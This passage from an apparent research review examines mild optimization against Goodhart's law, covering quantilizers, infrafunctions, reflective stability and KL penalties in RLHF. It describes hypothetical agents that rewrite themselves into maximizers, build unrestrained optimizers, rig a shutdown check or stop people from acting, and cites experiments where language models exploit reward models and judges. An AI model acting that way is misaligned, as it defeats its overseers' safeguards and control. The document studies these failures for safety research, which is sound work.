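| 1 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 3 |

An agent that knows about the mixture prefers a score of 3 to a score of 6, because a 6 almost certainly comes from an action with large errors. The agent is still maximizing, and it needs no randomness or reference distribution to pass over the highest score.

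How much correction the agent needs depends mainly on how heavy the tails of the error distribution are, meaning how common extreme errors are. The team varied the tails of the errors and of the true values. In most combinations, the expected true value kept rising without limit as the proxy score rose. The exceptions were combinations where the errors had heavier tails than the true values and tails at least as heavy as those of a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and that long tails can make optimizing the measure counterproductive.

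Errors don't always get worse as the proxy score rises. When the team combined three heavy-tailed sources of error with different averages, the expected true value rose and fell several times as the proxy score increased, a pattern they called "Goodhart's rollercoaster". An agent that only avoids the highest proxy scores would still be exposed to the drops in true value at intermediate scores.

Like Smith and Winkler's correction, this one fails if the agent misjudges its errors. In the last column of the table, for example, the agent still picks the 6. The team tested a similar mistake by mixing safe actions, whose true values varied little, with unsafe ones, whose true values varied a lot. An agent with only an estimate of the right beliefs judged the safe actions well but still misjudged the unsafe ones, because the corrected proxy it was maximizing was still an imperfect measure of true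 value.

The agent could also model its uncertainty about its own beliefs, but that model could be wrong too. The team suspected that adding more levels of uncertainty wouldn't help, since the agent's first set of beliefs should already contain everything it knows. They saw this as the reason to consider soft optimization, which could protect against errors in the beliefs themselves. They hadn't finished testing whether it does better than a plain Bayesian correction, so the report gives more support to the motive for mild optimization than to any particular method.

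One of their side results is relevant to Altair's question. Suppose an action consists of 100 numbers, the reference distribution is roughly uniform near the best action, and losses grow with the squared distance from it. Then only 0.5% of a quantilizer's picks have a loss below 90% of the cutoff, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its surface. Excluding the top-ranked actions would therefore hardly change such an agent's behaviour. The team didn't know whether real actions resemble points in such a space.

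A member of the team, Benjamin Kolb, later planned to test soft optimization on trained agents. His proposal for the 2025 camp, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, would train an agent to sample courses of action from a reference policy, restricted to those whose total reward exceeds a threshold. Since a sharp threshold is hard to train on, he would start with a gradual one and sharpen it during training. In an environment with random events, an agent that imitates successful runs may also act as if it could count on good luck. Kolb wanted to run the tests in environments with deliberate loopholes in the reward. His proposal leaves the choice of threshold to the designers, whereas Gillen would derive it from a measured error.

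### Which worst case to prepare for

One commenter on Gillen's post gave little weight to the optimality of his distribution, because almost every method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem. This includes a KL penalty, which penalizes a trained model for moving away from a reference model. A comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* likewise notes that KL penalties and picking the best of several samples are both optimal by their own criteria. Gillen's critic cared more about which method protects against the errors that designers actually face.

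Gillen agreed with this standard and claimed to meet it. He thought the main new contribution of his post was the argument that the right problem to solve is getting as much value as possible without selecting for overestimates. He added that his bound has an intuitive meaning and that designers don't have to guess it.

Being able to measure B is an advantage over a penalty whose size developers pick by trial and error. But the method also assumes that, within this limit, the errors fall where they do the most harm, and no measurement supports that. Gillen defended the assumption in his answer to Altair, arguing that an agent searching for high scores selects for errors in its favour, so it is reasonable to model the errors as an opponent's choice. He added that he wasn't very happy with this story and wanted people to look for alternatives. In the camp's examples, an agent with accurate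 knowledge of its errors could do better than one that prepares for an opponent.

A related proposal restrains the agent by stopping its training early. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post about a 2024 conference paper, treats each reward function as a direction in a space of possible behaviour. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving towards more proxy reward at first increases both. Eventually the agent reaches the boundary of the space and has to turn, after which the true reward may fall. Designers who know an upper limit on the angle can stop training as soon as continuing would lower the reward under at least one reward function within that angle of the proxy.

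John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". If a proxy is within some small ε of the true utility everywhere, maximizing it loses at most 2ε. In the well-known failures, the proxy stops working altogether in new circumstances, as when the British in India paid for dead snakes and people began to farm them. One of the post's authors conceded that two reward functions can seem close on the behaviour people usually see but be far apart by the paper's measure, which weights all states and actions equally, and added that the quantities the method needs are hard to estimate.

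Wentworth's objection has less force against Taylor and Gillen. Their bounds apply to the average over D, so they allow the proxy to fail completely on a rare policy such as snake farming. The agent can choose that policy at most 1/q times as often as it occurs under D. The protection is weaker for failures that are more common under D, and it doesn't cover circumstances that D doesn't include.

### Unfamiliar cases and remaining errors

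A generalization bound describes cases from the training distribution, and the factor 1/q extends it to cases that are rare there. It gives no useful information about a situation with zero probability in training, so the agent has to rely on assumptions about how similar that situation is to familiar ones. Gillen names this as one of the most important open problems. The labels are also limited to outcomes that people can evaluate. If people consistently overrate a certain kind of result, φ can learn the mistake and still pass every test on held-out labels.

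The agent doesn't learn about its goal after deployment either. One commenter worried that it might treat human values as a fact about the world and become arbitrarily certain that it had found them. Gillen replied that φ stays fixed, so the agent can't become more certain. This avoids the danger that the agent will stop listening once it has resolved its uncertainty, but it also means the agent can't correct a flaw in φ by itself.

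Another commenter thought Gillen had only limited the damage from Goodhart's curse, although the post's summary claims to solve it. Gillen agreed that his agent would still slightly favour policies that the proxy overrates. He expected this bias to stay constant as the proxy improved, even though the agent would then optimize harder. The example with bands does better than that, since the largest chance of a bad miss falls from 29% to 0.07% as the proxy improves.

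*Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a later post by Gillen, adds a check on the plan an agent has chosen. Designers describe what they want in several overlapping ways and leave some of the descriptions out of the agent's goal. For an agent that makes coffee, the goal might be a hot cup on the desk within five minutes. The held-back descriptions might require that there are no loud noises, the number of people in the house stays the same, and the agent uses the kettle in the kitchen. If a plan achieves the goal but doesn't fit the held-back descriptions, the goal probably has a loophole.

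An agent that knows about the check could design its plan to pass it. Gillen therefore wants to build the check into the goal, so that the agent pursues the goal if it is correctly specified and otherwise shuts down. The agent would then have an incentive to get an accurate result, as a patient does with a medical test. This works only if the agent treats the correctness of its goal as a fact it can discover but not influence, and Gillen expects that to be very hard to specify in an advanced AI. In 2023 he raised a similar worry about soft optimization, noting that a quantilizer might still build a maximizer.

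## Whether a randomizing agent stays mild when it can change itself

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on random choice, so it is worth little if an agent that can rewrite its own code stops randomizing. When Gillen raised this problem in January 2023, a commenter replied that quantilizing agents can be stable and that Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, would soon publish work on this, which Appel did later that year.

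### Why an ordinary utility function discourages randomizing

Appel begins with the case against randomizing. Under an ordinary utility function, a mixture of options is optimal only if every option in it is optimal. *Infrafunctions Proofs*, which accompanies Appel's post, proves this. If a mixture includes an option worse than some other option, moving its probability to the better option raises the average utility, so the original mixture wasn't optimal.

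In the courier example, the quantilizer saves 7.2 minutes on average. Replacing the main road with the motorway would save 8.4 minutes, and always running the red lights would save 10. An AI that judged changes to its own code by the minutes they save would make both changes and become a maximizer. If this reasoning always held, every alignment proposal that relies on random choice would fail for a smart enough agent. Appel set out to show that the reasoning has exceptions.

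One reply is that a quantilizer doesn't judge its own code in this way, because it also chooses at random whether to rewrite itself. The Arbital entry on LessWrong presents this as the important idea in quantilizing. If one plan in a million under the reference distribution D is "become a maximizer", a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it in each decision. But nothing besides these low odds keeps the agent from picking the plan, and over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of picking it at least once could reach 63%.

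Uncertainty about the true utility function doesn't give the agent a reason to randomize either, as long as it can assign probabilities to the candidates. It can then average them into a single utility function, and Appel's proposition applies to that function. A goal that supports randomizing has to combine the candidates in some other way.

### Goals that make randomizing the best choice

Appel's answer is the infrafunction, a set of utility functions that scores a probability distribution over options by the lowest expected utility any function in the set gives it. The name comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent plans for the worst of several probability distributions. Infrafunctions apply the same idea to utilities.

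Suppose an aid agency's AI can send one crate of food or one crate of medicine. Its goal contains two utility functions, one counting crates of food and the other counting crates of medicine. Sending either crate leaves the other function at 0, while tossing a coin to choose gives both functions an expected utility of ½. The coin toss scores ½ and either crate alone scores 0, so the AI strictly prefers to randomize.

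The coin toss helps only because the AI averages over it before looking for the worst function. If the AI looked for the worst function after the coin had landed, it would get 0 either way. In effect, the AI plays against an opponent who knows its probabilities but not how the coin will land. This fits Yudkowsky's view that randomizing helps only against an adversary.

An infrafunction can also be written as a concave score on probability distributions, meaning that a mixture of two distributions scores at least as high as the average of their scores. Appel proved that the two descriptions are equivalent. Under some technical conditions, every concave score corresponds to exactly one set of utility functions that is convex, closed and includes every function at least as high everywhere as one of its members. (Adding these higher functions never changes the worst case.) Designers can therefore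 start with the random behaviour they want and look for a concave score that it maximizes, knowing that the score equals the worst case over some set of utility functions. For example, if the score falls as the agent's choices diverge from a human's, exact imitation scores highest.

The theorem doesn't make that goal easy to find. Appel did not know what kind of uncertainty about utility would lead an agent to use softmax, a common rule under which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value.

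Some readers disliked the use of worst-case reasoning. One commenter felt that an agent shouldn't need randomness to be mild. The commenter also suspected that worst-case reasoning brings maximization back, because the results depend on the set having a suitable shape, and asked whether the agent could consider the worst 10% of possibilities instead of the single worst one. If the agent averaged over that 10%, the result would still be an infrafunction.

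So is the geometric mean of several non-negative expected utilities, as Appel also proved. Suppose the AI can now send four crates of food or one crate of medicine:

| How the AI combines the two functions | Chance of sending food | Expected food and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 100% | 4 and 0 |
| Geometric mean | 50% | 2 and 0.5 |
| Worst case | 20% | 0.8 and 0.8 |

Only the ordinary average makes the AI stop randomizing. Another advantage of the geometric mean is that units don't matter. If medicine came in quarter-size crates, so that the van carried four of them, the worst-case AI would change its probability from 20% to 50%, while the geometric AI would stay at 50%. Nash bargaining, a standard model of compromise, also settles a dispute between two parties by maximizing a geometric mean. Scott Garrabrant had been studying the same mathematical objects for that reason.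 He was interested in merging preferences, whereas Appel was more interested in guarantees.

### From quantilizing to maximizing

Jessica Taylor had shown that a quantilizer is the best response to a proxy whose average error under D is small. Appel generalizes this by measuring the error in different ways. For some number p of at least 1, the agent's goal contains every utility function V with

(E_D[|U − V|^p])^(1/p) ≤ ε.

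U is the proxy, and ε limits the size of the error. At p = 1 this is Taylor's condition. A larger p gives more weight to large errors, so it excludes utility functions that differ hugely from the proxy at a few rare actions. If an action has probability one in a million under D, the proxy could overrate it by up to a million times ε at p = 1, a thousand times ε at p = 2, and only ε when p is infinite.

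Appel's theorem gives the worst-case score of any distribution P:

score(P) = E_P[U] − ε × ‖P/D‖_r, where 1/p + 1/r = 1.

The last factor measures how strongly P concentrates on particular actions compared with D. It is the r-th root of the average under D of (P(a)/D(a))^r. At p = 1, r is infinite and the factor is simply the largest ratio of P(a) to D(a). The best distribution gives each action a probability proportional to

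D(a) × max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p−1),

where b is a cutoff that depends on ε. At p = 1 the exponent is 0, so every action above the cutoff keeps its proportion under D and every action below it gets nothing. That is a quantilizer. At p = 2 an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. When p is infinite, r is 1 and the concentration factor is always 1, so the penalty is the same for every choice and the agent takes the best action that D allows. *Infrafunctions Proofs* derives the score rigorously but argues for the best distribution only to "a physics level of rigor". The argument is that at the best distribution, shifting a tiny amount of probability between two of the chosen actions can't change the score.

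A small example shows how the agent decides how much to randomize. Four actions are equally likely under D, with proxy values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and p is 1. If the agent always takes the best action, it gets 3 according to the proxy, but its probability for that action is four times the 25% under D, so it loses 4ε. If it divides its choices equally between the best two, the average falls to 2.5 and the loss to 2ε. The table gives the scores for four values of ε:

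| Actions the agent chooses among | Score | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best one | 3 − 4ε | 2.6 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| The best two | 2.5 − 2ε | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| The best three | 2 − 4ε/3 | 1.87 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| All four | 1.5 − ε | 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent takes the top action if ε is below 0.25. It uses the top two for ε between 0.25 and 0.75, the top three between 0.75 and 1.5, and all four above that. No other mixture, such as taking the best action 70% of the time and the second best 30%, ever beats all four of these options.

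With ε = 0.5, an agent that turned itself into a maximizer of U would lower its score from 1.5 to 1. This answers the objection that a smart agent will drop its randomizing. Armstrong's satisficer, by contrast, has no reason to refuse such a rewrite. But the agent loses by the change only if ε is large enough. With ε = 0.1, it does best by its own goal if it acts as a maximizer, and an agent that does so would be just as stable.

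The value of p matters as well. With ε = 1, the same four actions give:

| p | Chance of the action worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 3 | Average proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 31% | 69% | 2.69 |
| Infinite | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 |

Appel credits Taylor and Kosoy with the case p = 1 and presents the range between quantilizing and maximizing as new. Designers who choose p = 2 get a more capable agent, but they have to know that the proxy has no huge errors for rare actions, and extremal Goodhart is a reason to doubt that.

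Appel's "Crappy Optimizer Theorem" examines what weak optimizers have in common. It describes a selection process by the score it achieves on each function and sets four conditions. Adding a constant to a function adds the same constant to its score, and multiplying a function by a positive number multiplies its score by that number. The score for the sum of two functions is never higher than the sum of their separate scores, and a function that is never positive never gets a positive score. Any process that meets these conditions gets the same scores as a maximizer limited to a certain set of probability distributions. Softmax violates the multiplication condition because doubling every value makes it favor high-valued options more strongly.

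A quantilizer fits the theorem's description if the process may return a distribution instead of a single option. It maximizes over the distributions that give no action more than 1/q times its probability under D. If that limit is only a restriction on the agent, the agent could score higher without it. The infrafunction makes the same limit part of the goal, so the agent has a reason to keep it. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues had hoped for a result like this.

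### Keeping the goal as events unfold

This is enough for an agent that makes a single choice, but an agent that acts over time also has to keep its goal after seeing what happens, and worst-case goals make this difficult.

Suppose a coin toss determines what the aid agency's AI can deliver. After heads, it must deliver four crates of food. After tails, it can deliver either four crates of medicine or two crates of food and two of medicine.

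| Choice after tails | Expected food before the toss | Expected medicine before the toss | Score before the toss | Score after tails, ignoring heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four crates of medicine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two crates of each | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Before the toss, the AI prefers to deliver only medicine after tails, because heads would already provide the food. If it stops considering the heads outcome once the coin lands tails, it delivers two crates of each instead. Knowing this, the AI would want to rewrite itself before the toss, much as Sally did on the game show.

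Appel avoids this with a specific rule for updating the goal. After the AI sees tails, it keeps both utility functions but halves what each can still gain, because the probability of tails was ½. It then adds the amount that heads contributed to each function's expected value, which is 2 for food and 0 for medicine. Delivering four crates of medicine now scores 2 on both functions, while two crates of each would score 3 on food and 1 on medicine, so the AI keeps to its original plan.

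The dynamic consistency theorem generalizes this. In any environment and after any sequence of events, an agent that maximizes the updated infrafunction does at least as well by the original infrafunction as it would by maximizing any other goal it might adopt at that point. The proof is short because the update gives each later plan exactly the score that the whole policy containing it had at the start, so whatever is best after the update was already best before it.

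The drawback is that an agent must know how likely the observed events were and what it would have done if something else had happened. In the example it needs to consider only one alternative, but an agent in the real world would have to track an enormous number. Appel calls this dependence on other branches undesirable.

According to Appel, a utility function that does well in other branches can "drop out", so that the agent accepts losses on it in this one. After tails, the aid agency's AI delivers no food because it would have delivered plenty after heads, even though that doesn't help the people who need food after tails. If one of the functions in the set represents a possible disaster, the agent might take a bigger risk of that disaster now because it would have been careful in other branches.

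### What the error bound assumes

Gillen liked infrafunctions as a description of a mild optimizer's goals, but he thought Appel had given the wrong reasons for their stability. He also thought most of the difficulty was hidden in the post's assumption that the proxy's average error under D is at most ε.

He argued that if this bound held, an ordinary quantilizer would already be stable without an infrafunction. For example, an agent that picks a policy once and follows it might have the option of building an unrestrained optimizer. If that policy has a proxy score of 1 and a true utility of −999, the proxy's error is 1,000. If the average error under D is at most 0.001, the policy's probability under D is at most one in a million, and a 0.01-quantilizer picks it with probability at most one in 10,000. The same argument applies to an agent that takes many actions, if it uses Gillen's method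 for building plans piece by piece.

The safety argument therefore depends on the bound, which may be false. If one policy in 1,000 under D builds such an optimizer, the average error is at least 1, or 1,000 times what the designers assumed. A 0.01-quantilizer would then build the optimizer 10% of the time if those policies had the highest proxy scores.

Gillen expects this problem with any simple reference distribution over policies, because such distributions don't clearly separate policies that build optimizers from the rest. Suppose one policy in a billion cures a disease by doing the research directly, and one in a million builds an optimizer that finds the cure. If both kinds score equally well, 999 in 1,000 of the successful policies build an optimizer, and no choice of q changes that proportion. Gillen thinks policies that build optimizers will always make up most of the probability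 in some region near the top of the ranking.

Gillen also questioned whether the dynamic consistency theorem was about the right property. The theorem shows that the agent has an incentive to keep its infrafunction whatever it observes. Gillen didn't see why stability required this, and asked whether an agent using causal decision theory could also be stable. Someone reminded him that such an agent would want a different theory in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor rewards people for how it expects them to choose. Gillen conceded the point and explained that he had a narrower property in mind. If an agent's way of deciding includes a safeguard against Goodhart's law, such as randomizing, the agent should almost never follow a plan that gets around the safeguard indirectly. The main danger is that doing a hard task usually involves creating new optimizing processes, which won't have the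 safeguard by default.

An agent could keep its own goal and still fail this test. For example, the aid agency's AI might keep both utility functions but also write a program that maximizes food deliveries by any means available. Under the dynamic consistency theorem, writing that program is an action like any other, and the agent may do it whenever the infrafunction gives the result a high enough score.

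### Boundaries, power and people

Gillen thought infrafunctions could help with this problem in a different way from the one Appel described. Designers could draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and familiar kinds of policy, and the worst-case utility would fall when the agent crossed one. The boundaries should be simple enough to learn from a fairly small number of mostly ordinary examples, or perhaps from an abstract description. Simplicity and caution would also make them harder for an optimizer to exploit. An infrafunction can hold many such boundaries and allow more optimization in some regions than in others, which Gillen found much neater than putting all this information into D.

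The other main difficulty of reflective stability, according to Gillen, is that a realistic agent must choose its next few actions without working out the consequences of every possible policy. An infrafunction over policies doesn't avoid that work, because someone must already have worked out the consequences of most policies to establish the error bound. An infrafunction over histories, meaning over what happens in the world, would let the agent work out as it goes that building a particular optimizer is a bad idea. This works only if the goal either treats the actions of the agent's helpers much like the agent's own or becomes very uncertain in unfamiliar situations. The agent would then also have a reason to build helpers that randomize, because it randomizes to protect itself against the worst case.

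But a goal about histories applies to everyone's actions. Suppose the worst-case utility is 0.8 in familiar situations and 0 in unfamiliar ones, and there is a 30% chance that people will cause an unfamiliar situation. The agent expects 0.56 if it leaves them alone and 0.8 if it stops them, so it has an incentive to stop them unless that would itself cross a boundary. An infrafunction over policies largely avoids this incentive, but it also doesn't track what the agent's helpers do. Gillen thought this disadvantage was unavoidable, because a goal that covers the consequences of those helpers will easily extend to all consequences.

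This is a serious problem for a design meant to be safe, because people regularly create situations with no precedent, and an agent that resists such situations could interfere with ordinary scientific or political change. Designers could exempt human actions, but the agent might then get people to cross the boundaries for it.

Gillen had offered his best guess at another remedy in January 2023, which was to penalize policies that gain much more power than people would expect the quantilizer to gain. Power would be measured by Alex Turner's attainable utility, which is how well an agent could achieve a range of other goals. An unrestrained helper would probably gain power quickly, so the penalty could catch it without anyone having to define "maximizer". But the designers would have to count the helper's power as the agent's own. A measure based on a list of goals can also miss harm that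 doesn't change the agent's ability to achieve those goals, as Taylor's objection to Armstrong's satisficer showed.

In the comments on the same post, Gillen said that impact measures treat a particularly bad symptom, while soft optimization addresses the cause. He accepted that one criticism of impact measures also applies to soft optimization, which is that an agent may gradually "drift off the rails". He hoped to use the first such AI to develop a more lasting solution, so he needed it to stay mild only for a limited time. Gillen has since said that most of what he wrote before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is.

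### Whether designers could know the bound

The discussion of Gillen's criticism turned to whether anyone could be justified in believing the error bound. A commenter reasoned that a quantilizer behaves as if it believed the bound, so every quantilizer should be stable. The commenter then saw that this couldn't be right, because the reference distribution might consist entirely of policies that turn the agent into something else. Gillen had the same reaction and thought the mistake was assuming the bound.

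The commenter wanted the reference distribution to be an accurate model of some agent already known to be acceptably safe, while Gillen had in mind a broad distribution that gives some probability to many kinds of behaviour. He expected that permitting only known behaviour would limit what the agent could do. He also asked how anyone would know that the modelled agent was safe, since estimating its average value well would require running it many times, and those runs would include its most dangerous behaviour.

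For example, to be 95% confident that fewer than one policy in a million builds a maximizer, designers would need to run about three million independent trials without a single maximizer being built. If the true rate is one in a million, about three of the policies in those trials would build one. The designers therefore need an argument for safety that doesn't depend on testing, and Gillen left open the possibility that one exists.

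The commenter suggested using human behaviour in a limited context, recorded through a particular user interface, as the distribution. People are not quantilizers and can't edit an AI's code by changing themselves, so "stop being a quantilizer" would not be in the distribution. This helps with direct self-modification, but the commenter conceded that "create a successor agent" could still be in the distribution, because people do write programs and train AI systems. The commenter saw no reason for a quantilizer to prefer building another quantilizer over a plain maximizer if people build both equally often.

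A quantilizer might well choose to build a maximizer. If 1% of human plans build one and those plans get the highest proxy scores, a 0.01-quantilizer builds one every time. In practice, the designers would also have only a trained approximation of human behaviour, and its errors could be most common among such rare plans.

The commenter was also unsure whether an agent that quantilizes at every step behaves like one that maximizes the infrafunction over a whole episode. The example of the assistant that asks for access to accounts shows that in general it doesn't. Appel's result for p = 1 applies to an assistant that quantilizes its whole ten-week plan, if D is a distribution over whole plans.

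### Three meanings of staying mild

The claim that a mild agent stays mild could mean that it has no incentive to rewrite itself, that it won't deliberately build a maximizer, or that it won't create one by accident. Appel proved a version of the first, but the other two remain unproved.

Even the proof about rewriting applies only to an ideal agent, which knows how its environment works, finds the best policy and updates its goal exactly as the theorem requires. The theorem also shows only that the original goal does "at least as well" as any other, so another goal might tie with it. By the Alignment Forum's definitions, the theorem therefore guarantees that the agent can approve of keeping its way of thinking, but not that it would reject every alternative. In some cases the agent does strictly prefer its original goal. For example, the agent with four actions and ε = 0.5 would lose 0.5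 by becoming a maximizer.

Other research on self-modification has similar limits. Abram Demski's project description *seeking collaborators* concerns "tiling", the study of when an agent will deliberately modify its successor and which properties it will leave alone. Demski wanted to prove tiling theorems for decision theories inspired by updateless decision theory. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, an October 2026 survey, describes the formal results on goal preservation as conditional results for idealized agents. Diffractor's later paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, applies worst-case reasoning to how the world responds to decisions, not to which utility function is right, so it doesn't extend the result on keeping a goal.

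Whether an agent will deliberately build a maximizer depends on what its goal implies about the maximizer's effects. An error bound that covered policies of building a maximizer would make the agent very unlikely to build one, but assuming such a bound means assuming most of what designers want to prove. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), Gillen proposes an agent that pursues its goal only if a plan made for that goal passes an independent check, and otherwise shuts down. He regards the design as reflectively stable because the condition is part of what the agent wants. In case the check is badly specified, he would make shutting down worth more to the agent than continuing, so that an agent able to rig the check would rig it to fail.

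A commenter doubted that the agent would leave the check alone. If it has complete and consistent preferences and prefers one plan to another, it can't be indifferent between shutting down and each of them, so it would have a reason to influence whether at least one of them passes the check. Gillen replied that the agent may well prefer one result but still needs a true answer to decide what to do. His analysis doesn't cover whether the agent's model of the world would stay stable, and a change in that model could alter what the condition means to the agent.

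Appel's theorem doesn't cover accidents, because it assumes an agent that knows the probability of every consequence of its actions. A real agent might start a process that optimizes harder than it expected, or train a successor whose goal differs slightly from its own. Checking successors first is difficult. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that must verify a proposed modification before adopting it, and relates this to Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide every question about how a program will behave. The paper also shows that an agent's true score can fall because its proxy differs from the real objective, even if the agent never changes its goal.

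The problem grows if the agent can change how it makes and approves changes. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a revised improvement process may relax its standards for accepting modifications, so designers have to recheck earlier guarantees after each revision. The survey lists as an open question how such requirements hold up over long sequences of updates in systems based on language models.

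## KL penalties and best-of-n sampling in language models

Companies that train language models to score well on a proxy often add a KL penalty, which looks like mild optimization. It lowers the model's reward as its output distribution moves further from that of a reference model. One forum commenter considers this a more elegant form of quantilization that developers adopted by accident, because their models produced nonsense without it. A KL penalty has much in common with quantilization but protects less well against rare disasters, and some developers have dropped it.

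### How a KL penalty differs from a quantilizer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model's score r(x) for an answer x is the proxy. Training then adjusts the language model to maximize

average r(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the distribution of its answers, π₀ is the distribution of the reference model's answers, and β sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is

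KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If a model always gives the same answer, and the reference model gives that answer one time in 1,000, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF typically includes the KL penalty because a model that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The reference model is often the same language model after training on demonstrations of good answers but before reinforcement learning.

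The distribution that maximizes this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which answers are good. Each additional β of reward makes an answer e (about 2.7) times as likely relative to the others.

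A q-quantilizer never makes an answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. The KL optimum has no such fixed cap, because the factor grows exponentially with the reward. Consider again a million equally likely actions with proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, one of which is disastrous. The table shows what happens if a flaw in the proxy gives that action a score above the normal range:

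| Proxy score of the disastrous action | Chance that a 0.01-quantilizer takes it | Chance at the KL optimum with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.998% |

The quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions, so it makes no difference how far the disastrous action scores above the others. The KL penalty does little to stop a model from exploiting a large enough error in the reward. Always taking the one-in-a-million action moves the model 13.8 nats from the reference. At 0.01 units of reward per nat, the penalty is only 0.14 units.

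A KL penalty still has a guarantee of its own, but under a stronger assumption. It follows from a standard inequality that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in one of their proofs. Writing U for the proxy, V for the true utility and E₀ for an average over the reference distribution,

average V ≥ average U − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) − β × log E₀[exp((U − V)/β)].

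The last term doesn't depend on the trained model, so maximizing the penalized reward also maximizes this guaranteed value. This guarantee needs a limit on the average *exponential* of the proxy's error, whereas Taylor's result for quantilizers needs a limit on the average error. A single rare but large error can make the average exponential enormous. If the disastrous action in the last row is worth nothing, its error of 1.2 adds about a millionth to the average error but e¹²⁰/1,000,000, or about 10⁴⁶, to the average exponential.

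### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-n sampling, the method that Jermyn analysed, the language model generates n answers and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

The usual formula for its KL divergence from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table applies it to several values of n and adds the average rank of the chosen answer:

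| Answers drawn | KL divergence in nats | Average percentile of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998 |

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper limit, not always the exact value. For example, if a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the best of 1,000 draws is almost always the better one. The true divergence is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

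Like a quantilizer, best-of-n limits how much more likely any answer can become, in this case to a factor of n. A limit on KL divergence alone is much weaker. Suppose an answer is disastrous, has the highest proxy score and has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model. Three methods that all move 10 nats from the reference can differ greatly in how often they produce it:

| Method | Largest chance of the disaster |
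|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 | 2.2% |
| Best of 60,000 | 5.8% |
| Any policy within 10 nats | 76% |

So developers who know only the KL divergence don't know how much more likely the worst answers have become.

### How true reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reported the first careful measurements of over-optimization. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized a language model against each proxy. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

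True reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward:

best-of-n: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model's size and training data. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n formula peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to its starting value at 25. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

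Reward models were more robust proxies when they were bigger or trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A bigger language model gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to over-optimize them, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

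They also varied the KL penalty, and the results weaken the case that it makes optimization safer. For a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but brought no measurable gain in true reward. It acted like stopping training early. The researchers cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

A later experiment had a similar result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter language model with another language model as the judge. The researchers tried KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and also no penalty. According to a stronger judge, every resulting model exploited its training judge to a similar degree.

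Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on human preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms, with GPT-4 judging quality.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

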